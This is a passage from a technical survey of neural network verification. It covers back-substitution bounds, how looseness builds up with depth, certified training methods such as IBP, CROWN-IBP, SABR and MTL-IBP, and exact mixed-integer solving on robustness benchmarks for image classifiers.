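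At a = 1/4 the two terms in x cancel and the bound is 1/2 everywhere, which is enough to prove A. No other slope gives a bound below 1/2, so B stays unknown even though it is true. C stays unknown because it is false and the bounds are sound. Later tools search for a good slope with gradient steps instead of using a fixed rule.

### Substituting back to the input

For networks with more layers, the tools repeat this substitution from the output back to the input. To find an upper bound on some output:

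1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. Collect terms. The result is an affine formula in the neurons one layer earlier.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs are left, then set each input to whichever end of its range makes the formula larger.

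The last step needs no solver. If each input value can change by at most ε, the formula's maximum is its value at the original image plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

Singh and colleagues show why it helps to trace bounds all the way back to the inputs. Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and a neuron s that adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Each ReLU outputs at most 2, so adding the two ranges gives an upper bound of 4 on s. The linear upper bounds on the two ReLUs are (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. When these are added, x₂ cancels, leaving x₁ + 2, which is at most 3 and so closer to the true maximum of 2.

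The same cancellation answers the query at the output. One class scores s + t + 1 and the other scores t, where t is the output of another neuron. DeepPoly's ranges for the two scores, [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], overlap, so comparing them doesn't show which class wins. But when DeepPoly bounds the difference between the scores directly, t cancels out and leaves s + 1, which lies between 1 and 4. The first class therefore always wins.

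The lines around a neuron depend on l and u, so the tool must compute the neuron's range before it can draw them. It works forward through the network, substituting all the way back to the input for each new layer. In a network with L layers of n neurons, bounding one neuron takes on the order of n²L operations, so bounding all nL neurons takes on the order of n³L². Zhang and colleagues derive the same figure for CROWN. Doubling the width multiplies the work by about eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by about four. For an exact solver, each added unstable neuron may double the number of cases.

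These methods still take much more computation than running the network. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) compares back-substitution with backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients in training. Backpropagation usually starts only from the last layer, which tends to be small, while back-substitution starts from every layer, including convolutional ones with far more neurons. In a poster on the same work, Serre, Müller and colleagues write that interval arithmetic needs only n²L operations. They also note that interval arithmetic is exact on ReLUs and approximate on affine layers, while DeepPoly is the reverse.

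### Looseness builds up with depth

Errors in early layers make errors in later layers worse. If the range [l, u] of a neuron is too wide, the tool may treat a stable neuron as unstable and bound it with two lines when one would be exact. If the neuron is unstable, the upper line sits −ul/(u − l) above the ReLU at z = 0, so doubling both ends of the range doubles the gap. Both effects widen the ranges in the next layer.

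Weng and colleagues ran Fast-Lin and an attack on the same 100 images for several fully connected networks, some trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and others on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The attack looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the network assign it to a different, randomly chosen class. The true radius lies between the two results.

| Network (layers × neurons per layer) | Certified by Fast-Lin | Found by attack | Ratio |
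|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.129 | 4 |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.148 | 7 |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.130 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0235 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.0187 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0218 | 16 |

On the digit networks, going from two layers to four cuts the certified radius to about a quarter, while the attack still needs changes of about the same size. Results on toy networks suggest that the bounds have become looser, rather than that the deeper networks are much less robust in ways the attack misses. The toy networks had 20 neurons per layer, few enough for Reluplex to find the exact radius. The attack overestimated this radius by about 4 percent on two layers and 19 percent on three, while Fast-Lin underestimated it by factors of about 2.5 and 3. The attack may not be as accurate on networks with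 thousands of neurons, however.

CROWN's more flexible slopes recover part of the loss. Zhang and colleagues reused the same images and networks and got radii 21 percent larger on the four-layer digit network and 26 percent larger on the seven-layer photograph network. That reduces the photograph network's ratio from about 16 to about 13. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022) expressed the errors that build up during back-substitution as explicit formulas and minimised them, which gave tighter bounds but longer running times.

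### Guaranteeing a good approximation is also hard

Weng and colleagues proved a limit on how closely a fast method can be guaranteed to approximate the true radius. Let r₀ be the size of the smallest change that alters the class, and r the certified radius. The approximation ratio is r₀/r, and the closer it is to 1 the better. They measured changes by the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the absolute changes in all the coordinates. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n on every ReLU network with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. The theorem is about large n in general, but as a rough guide, any fast method will certify less than about a ninth of the true radius on some networks of that size.

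The proof uses the set cover problem. One is given a collection of sets and has to pick as few of them as possible so that together they contain every element from 1 to n. Complexity theorists had already shown that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to get within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the smallest number, unless P = NP. Weng and colleagues turn such a problem into a network:

- Each set has an input, which is 1 if one picks the set and 0 if one doesn't. The original "image" is all zeros.
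- Each element i has a neuron that computes vᵢ = 1 − ReLU(1 − the sum of the inputs for sets that contain i). This is 1 if at least one of those sets is picked, and 0 otherwise.
- The output is ReLU(v₁ + … + vₙ − n + 1), which is positive only if every element is covered.

Picking a set changes one input by 1, so the smallest ℓ₁ change that makes the output positive equals the smallest number of sets that covers every element. A method that approximated the radius well would therefore approximate set cover well. This version works only if the inputs must be 0 or 1, because fractional inputs could make the output positive with a smaller total change. For real-valued inputs, Weng and colleagues add another hidden neuron for each set.

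This result partly justifies accepting loose bounds, because it rules out a fast method with a guaranteed small error on every network. But it covers only ℓ₁ changes, while most of the experiments here limit how far each pixel can move. Like the NP-completeness result, it also concerns only the worst case, and trained classifiers may be much easier. It also doesn't show that Fast-Lin's bounds had to be so loose. CROWN certified radii up to 26 percent larger in polynomial time, so at least some of the looseness was avoidable. Fast-Lin has no guaranteed approximation ratio either. In practice, the case for its bounds depends on how many useful properties they prove.

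### How far the new tools reached

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on 20 networks, including convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons, more than 170 times as many as the ACAS Xu networks had. The queries were also different. They used ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and allowed only pixels within δ of full brightness to change, and only by getting brighter. With δ = 0.085, 84 of the 784 pixels in the picture of the 8 could change. Proving robustness is generally harder when every pixel can get brighter or darker.

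The evaluation of AI2 used six values of δ between 0.001 and 0.085 for each image. On both convolutional networks, AI2 proved every property at the smallest δ and at least one property at the largest. On the digit network, zonotopes proved 80 percent of the properties at δ = 0.025 and at 0.045, where interval arithmetic proved none. More precise abstractions were sometimes too slow to use. General polyhedra, which can have any number of flat sides, took several days even on the smallest networks.

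The results on a fully connected digit network with nine layers of 200 neurons show what happened to the rest:

| Method | Proved, out of 60 properties |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 11 |
| One zonotope | 43 |
| Up to 64 zonotopes | 45 |
| Reluplex, one hour per property | 0 |

Reluplex found counterexamples to some of the 60 properties, so some of AI2's failures to prove a property were correct, but only Reluplex could show which ones. On networks of up to 600 neurons, where Reluplex usually finished within minutes, the two tools proved roughly the same properties. This suggests that AI2 lost little on these queries by being incomplete, although Reluplex crashed on some of them. When Gehr and colleagues removed the time limit on larger networks, Reluplex often needed more than 24 hours for properties that AI2 had proved within minutes.

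DeepZ's best-known result is that it proved 97 percent of the properties on a network with 88,500 hidden units, in 133 seconds on average. Singh and colleagues got this figure on a convolutional network for handwritten digits, with every pixel free to move by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of the 255 steps between black and white. They used the first 100 test images. Their results for the other large networks vary a lot:

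| Network | Hidden units | Radius | Proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST, Skip | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

On the digit version of ConvBig, tripling the radius raised the share of properties DeepZ left unproved from 3 percent to 63 percent. On photographs, DeepZ left half unproved at a radius of 0.006, about one and a half of those 255 steps. These percentages combine true properties that DeepZ failed to prove with false ones that no sound tool could prove, and larger radii produce more of both.

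DeepPoly proved more than AI2, DeepZ and Fast-Lin on a digit network with 610 hidden units, and Singh and colleagues tested it on networks as large as DeepZ's. They also used it to check whether a network gives the same answer after someone changes every pixel slightly and then rotates the image by any angle in a given range. For wide ranges, a single pass often failed to prove anything, because a box large enough to hold all the rotated images also holds many that no rotation produces. So they divided the range into many small parts and ran DeepPoly on each. If it proves the property for every part, the property holds for the whole range. The analysis of each part is still incomplete, but splitting a query this way can produce a proof where a single pass returned "unknown".

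Singh and colleagues had trained all the large networks in DeepZ's table with DiffAI, a method that runs abstract interpretation during training, so the networks had already adapted to this kind of analysis. Training can make a large difference. On the four-layer digit network, Weng and colleagues found that Fast-Lin's certified radius rose from 0.008 to 0.112 after adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. But DeepZ proved little more on adversarially trained fully connected CIFAR-10 networks than on ordinary ones. A larger certified radius can mean that the network has become more robust or that its behaviour has become easier to bound, and we cannot tell which from the radius alone.

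## Training networks to suit the verifier, 2017 to 2024

On one digit network, adversarial training had raised Fast-Lin's certified radius more than tenfold, although nobody had designed that training for Fast-Lin. Several groups set out to produce the same effect with certified training, which computes a verifier's bound at every training step and adjusts the weights to improve it. If this works, a loose verifier can prove a great deal about the resulting network. It then matters much less that the same verifier would return "unknown" for most other networks, and no other argument did more to make incomplete verifiers acceptable.

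### A loss that is also a guarantee

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make a loss L small on the training examples. The usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, is small when the correct class scores well above every other class. To train for robustness, one replaces the loss at each example with the worst loss anywhere in its neighbourhood. Wong and Kolter write the objective as

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max L(f_θ(xᵢ + Δ), yᵢ),

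where the maximum runs over every change Δ that moves no coordinate by more than ε.

Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at whatever input an attack finds. This loss is a lower bound on the maximum, so reducing it may not reduce the maximum. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an example with a picture of an 8. An attack with 200 gradient steps and ten restarts found no misclassification within a radius of 0.1, but an exhaustive search found a change within the same radius that made the network classify the 8 as a 2.

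Certified training uses an upper bound instead. Call the correct class's score minus the score of class j the margin over j. Cross-entropy is then ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−marginⱼ)), summed over the wrong classes, and it rises whenever a margin falls. If a sound verifier guarantees that the margin over j is at least mⱼ throughout the neighbourhood, then

max L ≤ ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ)).

Wong and Kolter prove a general version for any loss that depends only on the differences between scores and increases when a rival class's score rises. The right-hand side can also serve as a certificate, because if it is below ln 2 (about 0.69), every mⱼ is positive and the network is robust at that example.

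Gradient training also requires a direction to move each weight, and a bound is more useful for this than a solver's yes or no. The earlier network h can be written as ReLU(px) − ReLU(qx), with p = 1 and q = 2. For positive p and q, interval arithmetic's upper bound on h over x between −1 and 1 is p. Lowering p by 0.1 lowers the bound by 0.1, so the bound has a useful gradient. An exact solver that checks property B (h is at most 0.25) returns "proved" at p = 0.9, 1 and 1.1, so its answer has a gradient of zero.

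Lowering p and q together until p = 0 and q = 1 leaves the function unchanged, because the output depends only on p − q for positive x and is zero otherwise. The network is now −ReLU(x), and interval arithmetic puts its output in [−1, 0], which is exact. The same verifier now proves properties A and B, which were both "unknown" before. Many networks compute the same function, or nearly the same one, and certified training can move towards those whose bounds are tight.

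An exact solver could return more than a yes or no, such as the worst input in the neighbourhood, and training could use that, but the solver would be too slow. Wong and Kolter trained their digit classifier for 100 passes over MNIST's 60,000 training images, which required about six million worst-case losses. An exact solver that took one second per loss would need 69 days.

### Wong and Kolter's certificate

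Wong and Kolter start from the triangle used in Planet to enclose each unstable ReLU, which turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program. Solving one for every image and rival class would still be too slow. But each linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, and any valid solution of the dual, even a poor one, gives a guaranteed lower bound on the margin. Wong and Kolter show that the dual has almost the same structure as the backward pass that computes gradients, with one free number between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron. They set that number to u/(u − l), the slope that Fast-Lin uses, so a single backward pass gives the same bound as Fast-Lin.

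They compared ordinary and certified training on four data sets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), HAR (sensor readings of human activity) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The last column below is the share of test examples without a certificate, which is an upper limit on the error that any attack within the radius can cause.

| Data and radius | Training | Ordinary error | Error under attack | Guaranteed limit |
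|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | certified | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | certified | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR, 0.05 | certified | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | certified | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

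The bound certified none of the test images on the ordinary digit network. On the certified network, it failed to certify only 5.82 percent, and the network misclassified 4.11 percent either under attack or without any change to the image. Incompleteness therefore mattered very little for this network and this radius, since at most 1.71 percent of the images were robust but could not be certified. The only comparable guarantee at the time, which Raghunathan and others had obtained for a two-layer network, was a limit of 35 percent on the error rate.

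The training took five hours on one graphics card, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training. Most of that time went to finding the ranges l and u, which required sending one extra input through the network for every pixel and another for every unstable neuron. Wong and Kolter considered the method completely infeasible for full-size photographs without further shortcuts, but they expected it to scale better than exact solvers because the computation does not grow exponentially.

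### Training with boxes

In 2018, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev published DiffAI, the method used to train the large networks in DeepZ's evaluation. At every training step, DiffAI passes a zonotope, a box or a hybrid of the two through the network and penalises the worst margin the resulting shape allows. Zhang, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) that DiffAI could handle much larger networks than Raghunathan's method. Mirman and his co-authors saw an advantage in the more precise shapes.

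Gowal and colleagues disagreed and used only boxes. They called the method interval bound propagation, or IBP. It is the interval arithmetic of the earlier sections, arranged to run fast on a graphics card. Describe the box at each layer by its centre μ and its radius r, with one entry of each per neuron. A layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| replaces each weight with its absolute value. A ReLU then acts on the top and bottom of each range. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice. On a small digit network, one pass over the training images took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method.

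The final layer needs a set of worst-case scores, ẑ(ε), with the correct class at the bottom of its range and every other class at the top. The loss is

κ·ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(ẑ(ε), y),

where ℓ is cross-entropy, z holds the ordinary scores, and κ sets how much the ordinary loss counts. (Gowal and colleagues merge the last layer with the subtraction of scores, which tightens the worst case a little further.)

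This loss is hard to minimise from the start of training, because with random weights the boxes grow enormously from layer to layer. Gowal and colleagues therefore introduced the neighbourhood gradually. On CIFAR-10 they trained on the ordinary loss alone for 5,000 steps. Over the next 50,000 steps they raised ε from 0 to slightly above the target radius and lowered κ from 1 to either 0.5 or 0, then held both constant for the last 45,000. Without the schedule for ε, the method did not work properly.

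To measure the results they used an exact solver with ten minutes per image, followed by a linear program if time ran out, and counted an image as an error if neither settled it. They also recorded what interval arithmetic could prove by itself:

| Data and radius | Ordinary error, standard training | Ordinary error, IBP | Verified error, intervals alone | Verified error, exact solver | Best earlier verified error |
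|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.65% | 1.06% | 2.92% | 2.23% | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.65% | 1.66% | 8.21% | 8.05% | 19.32% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 16.66% | 29.84% | 55.88% | 49.98% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16.66% | 50.51% | 68.44% | 67.96% | 78.22% |

On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the exact solver certified only 16 more images out of 10,000 than interval arithmetic, the same crude method that had proved so little in AI2's evaluation. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, however, interval arithmetic missed nearly 600 of the images that the exact solver could certify, and the older method of Wong and others still performed better.

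Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal's team that the 68.44 percent result on CIFAR-10 depended on an extra adversarial loss that the published formula leaves out. Without that loss, intervals alone gave 73.52 percent.

Gowal and colleagues also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. They certified about 6 percent of the test images at a radius of 1/255, well above the 0.1 percent that guessing would give. But the network classified only 16 percent of the unmodified images correctly, compared with 51 percent after standard training.

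### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues found that training with IBP alone often diverges because its bounds are so loose at the start. CROWN's bounds are much tighter on an untrained network, but computing them for every layer takes too long. Their hybrid, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals to bound every hidden neuron and then makes a single CROWN-style backward pass from the output. Since a classifier has few outputs, this pass takes only about as much computation as running the network once per class.

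CROWN-IBP training uses a mixture of two guaranteed margins in the loss, (1 − β)·m_IBP + β·m_CROWN-IBP. Both are valid lower bounds, so any mixture with β between 0 and 1 is valid too. In most of the experiments β starts at 1 and falls to 0, so the loss uses the tighter bound at first and plain IBP by the end. With the same type of network, this reduced IBP's interval-verified error on MNIST at radius 0.3 from 8.21 to 7.02 percent, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to 66.94 percent. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, β stayed at 1 throughout and the error was 46.03 percent, about level with the result from Wong and others.

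It is a little odd that the best recipe at large radii threw the better bound away halfway through.

### Why looser bounds train better

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) studied this oddity in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They trained the same convolutional digit network with five different bounds, each time certifying with the bound used in training, at a radius of 0.3. To measure each bound's tightness, they added up how many images it could certify on a normally trained network across a range of radii, so a higher score means a tighter bound.

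| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy | Loss continuous? | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | low |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | low |
| CROWN-IBP, without the switch to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | high |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | high |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | high |

Training with IBP, the loosest bound, generally gave the best network. On CIFAR-10, IBP reached 29.0 percent, while no other bound exceeded 24.3 percent and CROWN ran out of memory. An exception was one Fashion-MNIST network, where CROWN-IBP beat IBP by 0.7 points.

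hBox's lower score must come from the training process, which fails to find weights on which hBox would do at least as well as IBP, rather than from tightness itself. Such weights exist because hBox keeps exact formulas through affine layers and stable neurons and uses intervals only for unstable ones, so it certifies everything that IBP certifies and sometimes more. On the weights for which IBP certifies the most images, hBox certifies at least as many, so its best result over all possible weights cannot be worse than IBP's. Jovanović and colleagues prove this for any pair of bounds where one is strictly tighter.

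The first of their two reasons is discontinuity. A tiny change in a weight can change which lower line CROWN uses for an unstable ReLU. Take the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1. For w between −1 and 0, CROWN uses the line at zero and gets a lower bound of 1, which is exact. As soon as w rises above 0, it switches to the sloping line and the bound drops to w, which is almost 0. Intervals give a lower bound of 1 in both cases. Gradients on one side of a jump like CROWN's don't reflect the bound on the other side, so training can cross to the worse side and fail to return.

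The second reason is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights shift by δ in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN divide by u − l at every unstable neuron, and these divisions compound through the layers, so their bounds can become ratios of polynomials whose degree grows exponentially with depth. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the worst-case degree is 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

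Every bound except IBP has at least one of the two faults, so the comparison above can't separate their effects. Jovanović and colleagues built new relaxations to fix one fault at a time, but the fixes usually made something else worse, and none beat IBP. In a more direct test, they widened IBP's ranges by a set amount and added artificial jumps to some versions. At one setting, the smoothly widened version certified 80.0 percent. A version with a few jumps certified 81.8 percent, and one with very many jumps only 57.0 percent, although both were strictly tighter than the smooth version. Having many discontinuities therefore hurts training, but a few can be worth accepting for the extra tightness. The researchers say they cannot put an exact figure on how much each property matters.

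The paradox applies only to training. Once the weights are fixed, a strictly tighter bound certifies at least as many images. When neither of two bounds is always tighter, a user can run both verifiers and accept a proof from either.

### What it costs

The most obvious objection to this kind of training is that it reduces ordinary accuracy. In Gowal's experiments on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, networks trained in the standard way misclassified about one photograph in six, and those trained with IBP misclassified about one in two. Few people would deploy an IBP network like that for a proof that covers a third of its inputs. Zhang and colleagues could change κ to lower ordinary error and raise verified error, or the reverse. At a verified error of 70 percent, CROWN-IBP had an ordinary error of roughly 45 percent, against 55 percent for IBP. But with both methods, networks with lower verified error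 tended to have higher ordinary error.

The formula r′ = |W|r suggests why. Positive and negative weights can cancel in the centre of the box, but their absolute values add up in the radius, so a network that relies on fine cancellations gets very wide ranges. Training to keep the radius small discourages such weights, whether or not they make the network fragile.

A second objection is that the certificates depend on the bound used in training. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with IBP and then tried to certify them with other verifiers that usually give much tighter bounds. These are the verified errors:

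| Data and radius | Intervals | CROWN | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

The rewritten network −ReLU(x) shows how this can happen. Intervals give the exact upper bound of 0 because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Fast-Lin's lower line for the ReLU, x/2, falls to −1/2 at x = −1, so its upper bound on the network's output is 1/2, and property B goes back to "unknown".

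The certificates are still valid, but certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier. Gowal and colleagues therefore used an exact solver for their comparisons. Otherwise, each training method would have looked best under its own bound.

The broadest objection to certified training is that it does nothing for a network that has already been trained. The bound certified no test examples for Wong and Kolter's ordinary image classifiers. Adversarially trained networks are also hard to certify, and Gowal and colleagues could not get any useful verified error for theirs within the time limit. The owner of such a network has to retrain it, which requires the data, a lot of computing (32 of Google's specialised processors for the CIFAR-10 networks) and accepting that the new network may behave differently. Certified training therefore does not make an answer of "unknown" any more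 useful when the task is to check a network as delivered.

### Training for an exact solver

Training did not necessarily favour incomplete verifiers, because people can also train a network to suit an exact solver. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues did so in 2018 with a solver that used mixed-integer programming, which gives each unstable ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1 and branches on those variables. According to Gowal and colleagues, Xiao's team added a training penalty that reduces the number of unstable neurons, which leaves the solver fewer branches to explore.

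The penalty gives no upper bound on the worst-case loss, so nobody knows during training how much the solver will be able to prove. Even so, on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, Xiao's network had a verified error of 19.32 percent and an ordinary error of 2.67 percent, compared with 43.10 and 14.87 percent for the improved version of Wong and Kolter's method. Training for an exact solver therefore gave the best result at that radius until IBP.

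Training against a loose bound can also make exact solving easier. Gowal and colleagues ran their exact solver on a small convolutional network they had trained with Wong's method. The solver timed out on 3 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.1, on 18 at 0.2 and on 58 at 0.3. This network had several thousand ReLUs, many times more than an ACAS Xu network. Certified training therefore weakens the case against exact methods too, at least for networks of this size. It did not help exact methods on ImageNet, where the solver was too slow and only interval bounds were available.

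### Smaller boxes, and a stronger verifier afterwards

By 2022, exact verifiers had become fast enough that verifiability no longer depended on training alone. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, took advantage of this with a method called SABR. An attack first finds a bad input in the neighbourhood. SABR then places a small box around that input, shifted if necessary to stay inside the neighbourhood, and runs interval arithmetic only on that box. The box's radius is λε, where λ is at most 1. As λ shrinks towards 0, the method turns into adversarial training, and at λ = 1 it is IBP.

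Cutting the input box to a tenth of its width cuts the output box to less than a tenth, so training puts correspondingly less pressure on the weights. The extra reduction comes from the ReLU layers, since affine layers widen every box by the same factor, typically between 10 and 100 in the networks that Müller and colleagues measured. In trained networks most neurons are inactive. If the box is small, they stay inactive and add nothing to its width, but a larger box activates some of them. Müller and colleagues prove that, when negative inputs are more common than positive ones, the average width after a ReLU layer grows more than proportionally with the width before it.

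The resulting loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, since the worst input may lie outside the small box. This doesn't affect the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the whole neighbourhood after training. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) calls SABR "unsound", but only because its training loss gives no guarantee. That paper also tried the small boxes on variational autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct data. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, certified performance improved, and ordinary performance improved much more.

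De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, asked whether the small boxes were needed at all. Their method MTL-IBP simply adds two familiar losses:

L = (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_IBP.

L_attack is the loss at an input found by an attack, and L_IBP is the interval upper bound on the loss over the whole neighbourhood. The weight α stays fixed throughout training. Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives IBP training. The true worst-case loss lies between the two terms, so the mixture may be above or below it.

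| Data and radius | IBP: ordinary / certified accuracy | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.06% / 56.18% | 79.89% / 63.28% | 80.11% / 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94% / 34.97% | 52.38% / 35.13% | 53.35% / 35.44% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.40% / 19.92% | 28.97% / 21.36% | 37.56% / 26.09% |

De Palma and colleagues took the IBP and SABR figures from other papers, some of which used networks twice as wide. They also chose their settings on the same images they report results for, which they describe as standard practice in the field, so all these numbers are probably somewhat optimistic. When they tuned SABR themselves on TinyImageNet, a smaller set of photographs in 200 classes, it did about as well as MTL-IBP, so choosing one weight carefully seems to matter more than the exact formula.

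At 2/255 the gain over IBP is 12 points of ordinary accuracy and 7 of certified accuracy. The best values of α there lie between 0.001 and 0.01, so the interval loss has at most a hundredth of the total weight. The attack loss still trains the network to resist attacks, but there is little pressure to keep its intervals narrow, so the network can use weights that improve accuracy even though they widen the intervals. This makes verification harder, because interval arithmetic returns "unknown" for many images on which the network is robust, and proving those cases takes tighter bounds and a search. De Palma and colleagues used branch-and-bound, which splits a query into cases and bounds each one. As they raised α, ordinary accuracy fell steadily, and the share of images that intervals could certify generally rose. The share that branch-and-bound could certify sometimes rose and then fell.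 The best α therefore depends on which verifier will be used, and it is larger for a weaker verifier.

Branch-and-bound helps much less at 8/255 because it is less effective on large neighbourhoods. Training therefore has to make the network easier to verify, and the best α is around 0.5. With that value, plain intervals certify 34.61 percent of images, close to the best result with branch-and-bound. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP beat all earlier published certified accuracies even when De Palma and colleagues used only incomplete verifiers.

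They also tested the assumption behind much of this work, that a training loss should match the true worst-case loss as closely as possible. Since they could not compute the true value, they estimated it by running branch-and-bound for 15 seconds on each margin. The closest match did not produce the best networks. The loss in the best setting was above the estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. Wong and Kolter had trained with a loss that was a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. Six years later, the most accurate certified ReLU networks were trained with losses that gave no such guarantee, so their certification depended entirely on the verifier.

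## Measuring what incomplete verifiers miss, 2017 to 2024

When an incomplete verifier answers "unknown", the user is missing either a proof that the property is true or a counterexample showing that it is false. The answer is the same in both cases, so finding out how often each one happens requires another tool.

For local robustness, the way to estimate what an incomplete verifier misses that takes the least computation is to attack the network. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy because each certificate proves that an image is robust. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound because each successful attack is a counterexample. The images in between have neither a certificate nor a counterexample. For Wong and Kolter's certified digit network at a radius of 0.1, the error under attack was 4.11 percent and the share without a certificate was 5.82 percent,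 which leaves 171 of the 10,000 test images undecided.

Since a failed attack proves nothing, attacks can reduce the second cost but never the first.

The lack of a counterexample matters most to whoever has to act on the result. A developer can use a counterexample to see what went wrong or add it to the training data. The Reluplex team planned to retrain an aircraft network because of a counterexample to property 8. A counterexample also gives a customer a reason to reject a network. If the verifier returns only "unknown", the supplier can reply that a better verifier might have proved the property.

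### An exact answer for one network

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, settled all 171 of those images. For each unstable ReLU with input x between l and u and output y, they add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, and y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

With a = 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x. Together the two settings describe the ReLU exactly. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the same conditions describe Planet's triangle. The solver can therefore get a quick bound from the triangles and fix a at 0 or 1 only where that bound is too weak.

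The exact error was 4.38 percent, assuming that floating-point rounding in the solver did not affect the result. The attack had found 411 of the 438 vulnerable or misclassified images and missed 27. The other 144 of the 171 undecided images, about five in six, were robust, but Wong and Kolter's bound had been too loose to prove it.

This took 3.5 seconds per image on average, or about ten hours for the whole test set on eight processors. The network has 4,804 ReLUs, but on a typical image only about 121 were unstable, and the solver settled more than 95 percent of the images without branching. Much of the speed came from good bounds. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the separate limits l and u with a single symmetric limit, as in several earlier solvers, the average time rose to 4,598 seconds.

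Training also affected how hard a network was to verify. Wong and Kolter had trained this network to have tight bounds. An adversarially trained network of the same shape had about 546 unstable neurons and took an average of 136 seconds. The solver reached its 20-minute limit on some images, so it could only place the error between 4.21 and 7.21 percent. By contrast, it reached its limit on just 0.31 percent of images for a photograph classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, because that network had also been given certified training.

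### Attacks miss more at larger radii

Tjeng and colleagues repeated the measurement on three more networks of the same shape, each trained for a larger radius. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Radius | Error found by attack | Exact error | No certificate | Undecided | Share of undecided that were violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 1.71% | 16% |
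| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 7.96% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 12.33% | 25% |
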